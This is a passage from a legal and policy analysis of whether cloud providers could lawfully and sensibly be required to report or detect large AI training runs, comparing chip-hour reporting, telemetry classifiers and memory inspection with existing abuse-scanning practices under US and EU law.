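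The rulings also rest on different evidence about Google. A witness in the Eleventh Circuit case testified that two files with the same hash are the same file, and that any change to a file changes its hash. In the Fourth Circuit case, a Google employee had stated that the company's hashes find "exact or very similar" images. The first description fits an exact hash and the second fits a perceptual hash, which is more error-prone. Thacker found no evidence of how accurate Google's system was. When the judges asked, the government's lawyer said the chance of a false match was about one in 9.2 quintillion, but conceded that no expert in the case had said so.

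Newsom cites the same figure and a Tenth Circuit ruling (2025) that accepted an error rate of one in 50 billion, the disputed figure for PhotoDNA. Newsom's confidence is reasonable for exact hashes, but courts should not extend it to perceptual hashes without evidence on the match threshold and the hash list.

The disagreement has made little difference to the outcome of these cases so far. The Fourth Circuit still upheld the conviction, because the police found the decisive evidence months later by other means. The American Spectator's *What Google Finds, the Government Sees* notes that the Second Circuit also let the evidence stand, because the police had acted in good faith. It also cites a study of 33,000 warrant applications in Utah, which judges reviewed in a median of three minutes each. Police who have a hash match to show the judge have little trouble getting a warrant.

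A flag from a training detector would give the government less to rely on than a match to a known file. Even Newsom's reasoning requires that somebody has already examined an identical file, and nobody has examined a new training run. He left open whether a search with no human involvement could ever qualify. Lu argues that if software flagged a run and no employee confirmed what it was, officials who read the data without a warrant could be going beyond the provider's search. They could read the provider's report, but they would need a warrant or the customer's permission to read the code. A judge might refuse the warrant, because training a large model is not evidence of a crime.

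### When the government orders the search

A law that ordered providers to scan would remove the main reason CSAM scanning is constitutional. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would not have turned providers into government agents, because it asked them to report training they knew about, not to search for it. That argument becomes harder to make as a law demands more. Providers don't appear to inspect the models their customers train, and if they started after Congress told them to, a court would be unlikely to believe they were acting for their own reasons. Providers could point to their acceptable-use policies, which forbid various malicious uses, but under *Ackerman* a company with some business motive can still be a government agent.

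A duty based on billing records is more likely to survive in court, because the government would be asking for chip-hour counts that providers already make for billing.

Even if a provider becomes a government agent, its scan may still be lawful. The Fourth Amendment applies only if the scan intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, and that depends on what the provider looks at.

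### How private are usage records?

In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by their bank, or in the telephone numbers they dial, because they give this information to a company voluntarily. Lu concludes that this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, probably covers records such as usage logs and the amount of computing a customer has bought, so the government could demand them without a warrant.

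The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided after Lu wrote, limits the doctrine. Police investigating a credit union robbery had obtained Google's location records for phones nearby at the time. The court ruled that this was a search, even though Google held the records and the police had obtained only about two hours of them. It did not overrule the cases on bank and telephone records, but explained that location records are different because they reveal far more than a bank statement does and people create them through ordinary phone use.

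A record of chip-hours is much closer to a bank statement. It shows what a business bought, the provider needs it for billing, and it reveals very little about anyone's private life, so Lu's conclusion is probably still right for billing records.

The outcome is less certain for the detailed readings that a classifier uses. A provider that records how busy each chip is, second by second, can work out what kind of task the customer is running, and a customer who rents the chips cannot really avoid producing those readings. A developer could argue that they reveal more than anything in the cases from the 1970s. The government would reply that they reveal commercial activity rather than a person's movements, and that the provider already collects some of them to keep its machines working. The government seems to have the better argument, but a law that made providers collect new readings would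 weaken it.

In *Kyllo* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal agents had carried out a search when they pointed a thermal camera at a house to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. Detecting training from heat or electricity use is clearly similar, but the ruling depended heavily on the special protection of the home. A data centre is not a home, and the provider can read the electricity meters in its own building.

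### Encryption

Lu argues that customers keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in data they encrypt or process with confidential computing. Courts have long protected the contents of a locked briefcase because the owner took steps to hide them, and encrypting data is also a step to hide it. A few lower courts have accepted this comparison for encrypted files and laptops.

Orin Kerr, a law professor and authority on the Fourth Amendment, disagreed in a 2001 article. He argued that encryption cannot create an expectation of privacy, partly because it resembles writing in code or in a foreign language, which the amendment did not historically protect. In his view, if the police obtain a letter lawfully, its author cannot complain that they translated it. Kerr's critics answer that anyone with enough skill can translate a language, but nobody can guess a good encryption key, so encryption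 works more like a lock.

Whether encryption adds legal protection matters less than it once did, because courts increasingly protect stored files either way. Thacker compares a Google Drive account to a filing cabinet and a digital file to a sealed envelope. The Supreme Court mentions emails, documents and photographs stored on Google's servers as things a user reasonably regards as his own. Kerr may be right that encryption adds no legal protection, but a developer's training data and weights would probably have some protection without it. The point is not fully settled, since Newsom called it a close question and did not decide it.

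### Can a customer sign the right away?

A provider could try to solve the problem with a contract clause that lets it scan for training runs. Courts disagree on how much such a clause would achieve. In *Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California held that a man had consented to Microsoft's search of his OneDrive folders by accepting its terms of service. In *Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that customers could still expect their emails to be private from the government even though the terms of service let the provider read them.

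Thacker follows the second approach. Hotel guests know that cleaners will enter their room and may report anything illegal they see, but don't expect the police to walk in and search it. Similarly, when Google warns users that it may look for illegal content, it isn't inviting the government to do so.

Consent can also depend on how the terms of service are worded. In *DiTomasso* (2014), a New York court found consent in a policy that clearly said the provider would help the police, but not in one that mentioned law enforcement only in passing. According to Lu, no major cloud provider's terms say that it will monitor customers' content for law enforcement. Kerr thinks terms of service should have no bearing on consent, partly because hardly anyone reads them. That reason is less convincing for a developer whose lawyers negotiate a contract worth billions of dollars. But if a law required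 every provider to include a monitoring clause, the developer could fairly argue that it had no choice but to accept it.

### Tests that reveal only contraband

Some inspections for illegal goods do not count as searches under the Fourth Amendment. In *Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel and found bags of white powder, and a federal agent tested a trace of it for cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the test was not a search, because it could show only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing cocaine. In *Caballes* (2005), the Court applied the same reasoning to a police dog that sniffed a car for drugs.

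A hash match looks rather similar, because it reveals only whether a file matches a listed image. Possessing CSAM is a crime, so if the list and the matching were perfect, a match would reveal only contraband. The government could then argue that even compulsory hash matching is not a search.

Thacker rejects the related argument that a match allows the police to open the file. A chemical test gives only a yes or a no, whereas an officer who opens a file sees everything in it. If the match was wrong, the officer sees a private, legal picture. Even flawless software can produce a wrong match if a person put a legal image on the list. In one case that Thacker cites, Facebook reported two images that turned out not to meet the legal definition, and an FBI agent had already viewed both without a warrant.

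She did not have to decide whether the matching itself would be a search if the government ordered it, because Google had done it voluntarily. The answer should depend on the error rate. Checking exact hashes against a carefully reviewed list is fairly close to the chemical test, but Amazon's scan of its training data is not, because it produced many false positives.

Even a perfectly accurate training detector would fail this test, because it would usually reveal lawful activity. In *Caballes*, the Supreme Court distinguished the drug-sniffing dog from the thermal camera in *Kyllo* because the camera could detect lawful activity as well as lamps used to grow marijuana. A training detector could also reveal a commercial secret, such as that a company has begun training a new model.

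Congress could try to get around this by making it a crime to train a model above a set size without declaring it. If the provider then scanned only customers who had declared nothing, a correct flag would always indicate a crime. But the classifiers tested so far also flag some work that is not training, so some flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. The contraband argument is therefore of little use for defending scans for training runs. A government that wanted to order detection would do better to rely on the weaker protection of usage records.

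### Making providers judge their customers

Providers themselves could challenge the law under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, including the freedom not to speak. Companies sometimes argue that laws requiring them to disclose information violate this freedom. Under the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision (1985), the government can generally require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, as long as the requirement is justified and not too burdensome.

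Lu thinks a requirement to report a customer's name, the date of a run and the computing it used would pass this lenient test. A provider already has most of these facts, and national security is a strong enough reason to ask for them. The provider might object that dishonest customers could split their runs to avoid a report, but a court applying this test would probably let the government decide how much this matters.

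A duty to decide whether a model could help with cyberattacks is harder to defend. The provider would have to guess what the model is for, what it will be able to do and which uses count as malicious. Lu argues that such a report would contain opinions, so a court might apply a stricter test. She thinks the 2024 draft rule has this problem. The technical conditions that the Commerce Department planned to publish would have reduced it. Requiring providers to report that a customer is "probably training" raises a milder version of the same problem, which a law could avoid by having providers report chip-hours and officials interpret them.

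Lu's other First Amendment argument concerns encryption. A law that made providers inspect data their systems are designed not to see would force them to write software to break their own protection. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would bypass the security of a dead attacker's iPhone, and Apple argued that this was compelled speech. The FBI got into the phone by another method, so no court settled the question. Lu argues that cloud providers have an even better case than Apple did, because a back door would contradict their public promises about privacy and would affect every customer rather than one phone.

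The First Amendment argument is plausible but untested. It relies on rulings that computer code can be speech. The two best known, *Bernstein* and *Junger*, concerned academics who wanted to publish encryption code to share ideas, and the court later withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion. A provider's security software mainly performs a task, and some legal scholars think such code is not speech at all. A back door would probably face a stronger challenge under the Fourth Amendment, because its whole purpose would be to let the government see data that customers had secured.

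### Inspecting the provider's records

Governments routinely inspect businesses without suspecting them of a crime. The Supreme Court limited such inspections in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of their guests and show it to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The court did not object to the duty to keep the register, but it struck down the inspection rule because hotels had no chance to have a neutral official review a demand before complying.

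The US Supreme Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, which officials may inspect without a warrant if the law limits when and how they do so. It has recognised only four: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, although cities and states have regulated them for a long time. Cloud computing has a much shorter history of regulation, so it would have little chance of being added.

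Under *Patel*, Congress could still require providers to record which customers used more than a set number of chip-hours, and let officials demand those records as long as the provider could first contest the demand. A cloud provider's billing records are much like a hotel register, which contains names, dates and room numbers, while the customer's code and data are more like the contents of the room. By this analogy, an inspection law could fairly easily cover the billing records, but it would not give officials the right to search the code and data.

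In 1974 the Supreme Court also upheld a rule requiring banks to report large cash transactions without any demand from the government, rejecting the banks' Fourth Amendment challenge. It did not decide whether the rule violated customers' rights, because the customers who sued had not shown that they made transactions that large. A developer above a training threshold could show that the law affected it, so a court would have to consider its objection. The government would rely mainly on the third-party doctrine in response.

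### The EU's ban on general monitoring duties

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids any general obligation on providers to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar ban from an older directive in a 2012 case about the social network Netlog. A Belgian music-rights society wanted Netlog to filter all its users' content for copyright infringement. The court ruled that EU law did not allow such an order, because it would require Netlog to monitor nearly all of every user's data.

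The ban covers only general obligations. In 2019 the court accepted that a national court could order Facebook to find and remove copies of a particular post that a court had already declared unlawful. Hash matching for one listed image is a little like such an order, but a classifier that examines every customer's work is much more like the filter in the Netlog case.

The act treats cloud computing as hosting, which it defines as storing information that a customer provides. Files on a rented disk clearly fit this definition, but a program running on a rented chip is a less clear case, since the customer is paying more for processing than for storage. Still, the code, training data and weights have to be stored on the provider's machines while the program runs, so a court would probably apply the ban to them. If it did, a national law that made providers search all their customers' content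 for training runs would be invalid.

A duty to report chip-hours would probably fall outside the EU's ban on general monitoring. The provider creates those records itself rather than storing them for the customer, and it would not be looking for illegal activity, since training a large model is lawful in the EU. The position of chip telemetry is less clear. A provider that collected it from every customer to find out what they were running would be doing something close to general monitoring, even if it never opened a file. A law could reduce this risk by requiring telemetry only from customers above a high threshold.

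The ban is also easier to change than a constitution, because the Digital Services Act is ordinary EU legislation. The EU could pass another law that makes an exception, as the European Commission proposed for CSAM. That law would still have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects privacy, personal data and the freedom to run a business. In the Netlog case, the court relied on those rights as well as the ban, and objected that the network would have to pay for a costly, permanent filter. A report on a few very large customers, drawn from billing records the provider already keeps, would cost far less and expose hardly any personal data.

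## Do the existing practices justify scanning for training runs?

A law on scanning for training runs could survive in court and still be a bad law if the information isn't worth what customers lose when providers collect it. Supporters of this scanning cite abuse scanning because society seems to have already accepted a similar trade-off there.

### The case for the precedent

Cloud providers already look at what their customers run and store. Google reads the memory of virtual machines from the hypervisor, underneath the customer's software, and several companies match users' files against lists of known abuse images. Customers accept this by contract. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argues strongly against moving such scans onto people's phones, but notes that customers consent to scanning on a company's servers when they register.

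Counting chip-hours is much less intrusive than either kind of scan, because the provider needs only its billing records and reporting would affect only the few companies that can afford a frontier run.

The count would also give governments an independent check. Heim and colleagues point out that officials often rely on developers' own reports about frontier models, and that developers have growing incentives to obscure the results. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 also place their duties on developers. A cloud provider's bill is evidence from someone other than the developer. Tax authorities similarly use employers' wage reports to check what employees declare.

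### The case against it

The argument for treating abuse scanning as a precedent relies on the premise that if a more intrusive search is acceptable, a less intrusive one must be too. That follows only if the reasons for the two searches are about equally good. For example, a patient who undresses for a doctor hasn't agreed to let her employer read the doctor's bill, even though the bill reveals much less.

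Sceptics say the reasons for the existing scans don't apply to training runs. A training run is lawful and often secret, doesn't harm a customer who would want it found, and doesn't match any known example.

Abelson and colleagues also expect any scan to spread to new purposes: "Once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." Arguing from precedent can contribute to this spread. Heim and colleagues support new duties for AI by citing the laws on CSAM and laws against terrorism that may require providers to monitor and restrict harmful content. If governments extend such duties to training runs, people who want to extend them further will be able to cite that as a precedent too.

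### The four practices compared

The table gives the usual case for each practice and leaves out many exceptions.

| | Cryptocurrency mining | Malware | Known CSAM | Large training runs (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider inspects | Usage data and network records; memory, if the customer leaves the scan on | Copies of disks, memory and network records | Files that users upload or send | Billing records; perhaps chip and power readings; in the most intrusive design, memory or code |
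| Is the target illegal? | Only in some cases, such as on a stolen account | Using it against others is | Yes, even to possess | No |
| Who benefits? | The customer and the provider | The customer and other users | Abused children; the provider's reputation | The public, if officials can act on the information |
| Consent | Customer's choice of security product; contract terms for the provider's own policing | Mostly the customer's choice | Terms of service | None yet; a new clause or a law would have to replace it |
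| Certainty of a match | High for a known miner's code, lower for heavy use | High for a known file | High for an exact hash, lower for a perceptual one | High for chip-hours, lower for "this is training", none for the model's purpose |
| What follows a flag | A warning, sometimes suspension | A warning to the customer | Removal, a report and often a closed account | Undecided: a question, a report or a refusal of service |

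### What the differences mean

Training is lawful, but that does not rule out a duty to report it. American banks must report large cash transactions, most of which are presumably lawful. Illegality matters more for what a provider can do after a flag. Nobody has a right to keep CSAM, so a service can delete it and close the account. Training a large model breaks no general law, so a flag could justify asking the developer a question or entering the run in a register, but hardly suspending the account.

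Supporters have more trouble showing who benefits from scanning for training runs. Existing scans deal with harm that is already happening, such as theft of computing or the circulation of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A training run may never harm anyone, and reporting one helps only if officials can act on the report, for instance by asking for safety tests before the developer releases the model. Supporters can correctly reply that CSAM matching also works against the user to protect someone else, but no one disputes that CSAM is harmful. The case for reporting training runs depends on how dangerous frontier models are and what governments would do with the reports, and abuse scanning provides no evidence on either point.

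Consent is also a weaker argument for scanning training runs than for scanning shared material. Abelson and colleagues connect consent with sharing: companies agree to host or transmit only certain kinds of material, and they search customers' data to stop people sharing the rest. A developer who rents chips is not sharing anything with other users. The researchers' rough test is whether people intend a system to be a private space, whatever the technology, and they treat cloud storage as a grey area. By that test, a rented cluster seems closer to a laptop than to a social network. This is a good objection to opening a developer's files, but a poor one to counting chip-hours, because the provider creates that record itself and needs it to bill the customer.

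The lack of a known example to match is a problem for only some designs. Counting chip-hours, like reading an electricity meter, requires no matching. The provider has to guess only when it tries to tell whether a customer was training a model or serving one to users, and nobody has published a test of such guesses on a cloud provider's real customers.

Secrecy is more of an objection to reporting the number of chips a developer has rented to a government than to counting them, since the provider already knows the number. Reporting it would increase the number of people who could leak it, and a competitor who learned it might infer when a new model was coming. A law could specify which officials may see a report and punish leaks. It could also forbid a provider to share the number with its own model-building staff, though outsiders would find it hard to check whether the provider complied.

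The small number of customers also makes mistakes easier to handle. A service that matches billions of pictures has to automate most of its decisions, and Google's mistaken suspension of Railway suggests how much damage an automated decision can do on a cloud platform. A law on training runs could instead require someone at the provider to speak to the customer before taking any other step.

### Does scanning spread to new purposes?

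Hash matching did spread from abuse images to terrorist content. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up a shared database for terrorist images and videos, and about a year later it held more than 40,000 hashes, according to eWeek. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which the companies founded, now runs it. The database mainly used a hash function from Facebook, but GIFCT (2021) reported that it also supported PhotoDNA, which Microsoft had helped develop to find abuse images.

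The database's scope then widened. At first, companies could add only material from groups on a UN sanctions list, such as al-Qaeda and Islamic State, because there was no agreed international definition of terrorism. In 2019, after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, they began to add attackers' footage of their own violence. GIFCT has since allowed attackers' manifestos and links to such material.

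There were sensible reasons for these extensions. The original rule covered almost only Islamist material, and it excluded the manifestos of far-right gunmen whose writings had inspired further attacks. GIFCT also commissioned a human rights assessment and published experts' advice before adding manifestos. But terrorist material is harder to define than CSAM, because whether a video glorifies an attack or reports on it can depend on who is watching. By July 2021 the database held about 320,000 items, and GIFCT classed 77 per cent of them as glorifying terrorist acts and only 0.1 per cent as imminent, credible threats.

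Abelson and colleagues describe a worse example from China, where the government required filtering software called Green Dam on every PC sold from 2009. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for political and religious terms, such as the name of the banned Falun Gong movement, and reported them. A flaw in the program let any website a user visited take control of the computer.

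Trump's 2021 order on identity checks for cloud customers was about foreign hackers, and Biden's 2023 order extended the plan to AI training before those checks had come into force.

None of this proves that a scan for training runs would spread to other uses. GIFCT's members adopted the technique but built a separate database instead of adding to the CSAM lists, and each company still decides what to do about a match. China's government could use Green Dam for censorship without having to justify it in an independent court. Providers also sometimes give up a power to search. In 2012 Microsoft read a blogger's Hotmail messages to find out who had leaked its software. When this became public, the company defended the search, but a week later it promised to stop inspecting customers' private content itself and to refer such cases to law enforcement, the Associated Press reported.

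The history does give us reason to ask how easily someone could redirect a system. Abelson and colleagues recommend building surveillance tools that can do only one job, like the feature that stops photocopiers from copying banknotes. Hash matching can be redirected by whoever controls the list, because the list determines what the system looks for. A duty to report chip-hours is much closer to a single-purpose tool, because a government would have to lower a published threshold to widen it, and every provider would notice.

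### Apple's plan to scan phones

In August 2021 Apple announced that its devices would check pictures against hashes of known CSAM before uploading them to iCloud Photos. Users could avoid the check by not using iCloud Photos. The design used cryptography to prevent Apple from learning about pictures that did not match.

Abelson and colleagues objected mainly to running the scan on the phone itself. Server scans cover what people upload, but with a small software change, a scanner on the phone could cover everything stored on it. The hash list had to stay secret, so users could not tell whether somebody had added a photograph of a protest to it. A scanner on every device would also give attackers a new target. The researchers concluded that no design could help the police substantially without unduly endangering law-abiding people.

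Apple had postponed the plan in September 2021, a month before their report came out. In December 2022 it told Wired it had abandoned the plan, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). iClarified's *Apple Abandons Planned 'Backdoor' for iPhone* (2022) quoted the company as saying it would instead invest in Communication Safety, a feature that intervenes when children send or receive nude pictures.

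Sarah Gardner, who runs the child-safety group Heat Initiative, wrote to Apple in August 2023 that its abandoned scanning system was meant to remove millions of abuse images and videos from iCloud. Apple (2023) replied that it could not have carried out the plan without endangering users' security and privacy. It added that scanning for one type of content could create a desire to search for others, and asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity.

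Apple's withdrawal of its scanning system is weak evidence that scanning expands beyond its original purpose, because the system never ran and Apple only predicted this expansion in its letter. Apple also had commercial reasons to withdraw, since it sells its products partly on privacy. Still, even with excellent engineers, Apple failed to find a convincing way to assure users that a scanner would be used only for its intended purpose.

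Most of these objections have little to do with counting chip-hours, which needs no scanner on the customer's side and no secret list. They apply more to running a training classifier inside the protected part of a customer's hardware. Like Apple's scanner, the classifier would be an outsider's detector in a space the customer considers private, and an update could change what it looked for.

A provider could reassure customers by publishing the classifier, which it could not do with a list of abuse images. But publication also helps evaders. Rahman and Tajdari accept that risk and invite other researchers to defeat their classifier so they can improve it.

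### Microsoft's action against an Israeli military unit

One of Microsoft's investigations resembles a search for training runs more than any of the abuse scans do. In August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid this use. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services (Smith, 2025).

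According to Microsoft's own statement, the decision rested on business records. Smith wrote that "at no point" had Microsoft accessed the defence ministry's content. By the company's account, the reviewers examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and other company records. They found evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that the law firm it hired, Covington & Burling, did not look at the content either.

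A provider that enforced a clause on training would be in a similar position to Microsoft. Microsoft's customer was a large public body rather than an anonymous thief, and Microsoft acted under its contract, using what it already knew about the customer's usage. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that it had kept to the terms, which would be sensible before acting against an AI developer too.

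But Microsoft did not discover the problem. The unit had reportedly kept phone calls on Azure since 2022. Microsoft (2025) said in May 2025 that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. The company opened the second review only after The Guardian made more precise allegations. Smith acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft presumably had the storage bills all along, but could not see from them what the unit was storing.

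Storage records are poor evidence of surveillance. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*, leaked documents put the Israeli military data on Microsoft's Dutch servers at 11,500 terabytes, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to the unit. Satellite images or backups could fill the same space. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) criticises the inquiry for leaving open what the data were and how the military used them. A threshold for training runs avoids much of this difficulty because it concerns the amount of computing. Usage records would be better evidence of a run's size than they were of surveillance, but they would reveal just as little about its purpose.

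The unit also seems to have taken its data elsewhere. The Decoder reported that, according to the Guardian's sources, the unit planned to move the data to AWS. A developer who disliked one provider's rules could leave too, although tens of thousands of available AI chips are harder to find than disk space. A clause in one company's contract would mostly push such customers to a competitor. A law covering every provider in a country would prevent that within its borders, but Heim and colleagues warn that developers might then move to countries with less oversight.

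A provider's own staff may not tell headquarters everything they know about how a customer uses its systems. The Decoder cites a report in Globes, an Israeli newspaper, that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli office had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The employees who know a large customer best often depend on keeping its business, and the same would presumably be true of a sales team whose main customer was an AI developer.

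In June 2026 Microsoft promised tighter human rights controls on its work with national security agencies (Davies and Abraham, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, 2026). Its five steps include closer reviews before it signs national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, but none adds technical monitoring of customers. The case is therefore a closer precedent than abuse scanning for investigating a customer once a provider has a reason to, but it is hardly a precedent for detection.

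### Reporting large usage

A duty to report customers who use more than a set number of chip-hours is justified if governments have a real use for the information. Providers already have accurate figures for each customer's usage, and the duty would affect very few customers. These reasons hold whether or not providers also scan for abuse. Banks' reports of large cash transactions are a better precedent than abuse scanning, because they too are triggered by an amount and don't accuse the customer of anything.

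The report should go to a named authority and stay confidential. Developers that own their data centres should also have to report, since otherwise the rule would give large companies a reason to stop renting. Heim and colleagues similarly say that an AI company should not be able to avoid the rules by classing its computing as internal.

The main danger is that governments would keep lowering the threshold. They would have a reasonable case for it, because some dangerous models may need far less computing than a frontier run. On the assumptions that put a run of 10²⁶ operations at $139 million, a run of 10²³ operations costs about $139,000. A threshold of 10²³ would cover many universities and small companies, and the argument that the duty affects only a few rich developers would no longer hold. A legislature could guard against this by letting the regulator raise the threshold as computing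 gets cheaper but requiring a new vote to lower it.

### Classifying telemetry

It is too early to require providers to classify workloads from chip or power readings. The nearest existing practice is Google's policing of cryptocurrency mining, which is not a reassuring model because there are complaints about mistaken suspensions and no published error rates.

Detailed readings can also reveal more than whether a customer is training. The nine that Rahman and Tajdari use are fairly coarse, but they cite a slower method that used finer measurements to identify inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, and an experiment in which the magnetic field around a GPU's power cables revealed the structure of a neural network. A provider that builds its own models would have an interest in such details about a competitor. So the risk that scanning will spread to other uses is greater than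 with billing records. Someone could train a new classifier on the same readings to answer a different question, and customers might never know.

The law would also have to set the classifier's sensitivity. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer a setting that catches every training run and a provider to prefer one that rarely bothers legitimate customers. A provider left to choose could technically comply with a detector that hardly ever flagged anyone.

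A trial would be reasonable. Providers could run a classifier on customers who are already above the reporting threshold, compare the results with what those customers say they are doing, publish the error rates, and then delete the detailed readings. If the classifier did well, governments could require providers to use it on the few large customers who had not explained their work or whose explanation was doubtful. Providers should never suspend a flagged customer without first asking about the flagged activity.

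### Inspecting memory or code

Existing practice does not justify routinely inspecting a developer's memory, code or training data. Existing scans protect the customer or look for known illegal files, and a search for training runs would do neither.

Inspection would also add little to what a regulator most needs to know, because the customer's bill already shows roughly how large a run could be. It could help with finer questions, such as which data a model was trained on, but a government can require the developer to answer those directly. Lu draws nearly the same line between objective usage figures and customers' encrypted data.

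Giving providers access to customers' memory would also make theft easier. If AWS had to inspect that memory, it would need to build access that it says its Nitro System lacks. An intruder who gained that access could copy the weights of valuable or dangerous models, which Heim and colleagues want providers to protect. Apple gave a similar reason for dropping its own scanning plan, saying that scanning stored files would create new openings for data thieves.

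Narrower kinds of inspection are easier to defend. A developer might agree to prove a fact about its run, perhaps with the confidential computing tools that researchers hope to build. A court might authorise a search of one customer's files if there is evidence of a crime. Abelson and colleagues consider court-authorised scanning more consistent with human rights law than scanning everyone. Such an order would be of limited use against a customer using confidential computing.
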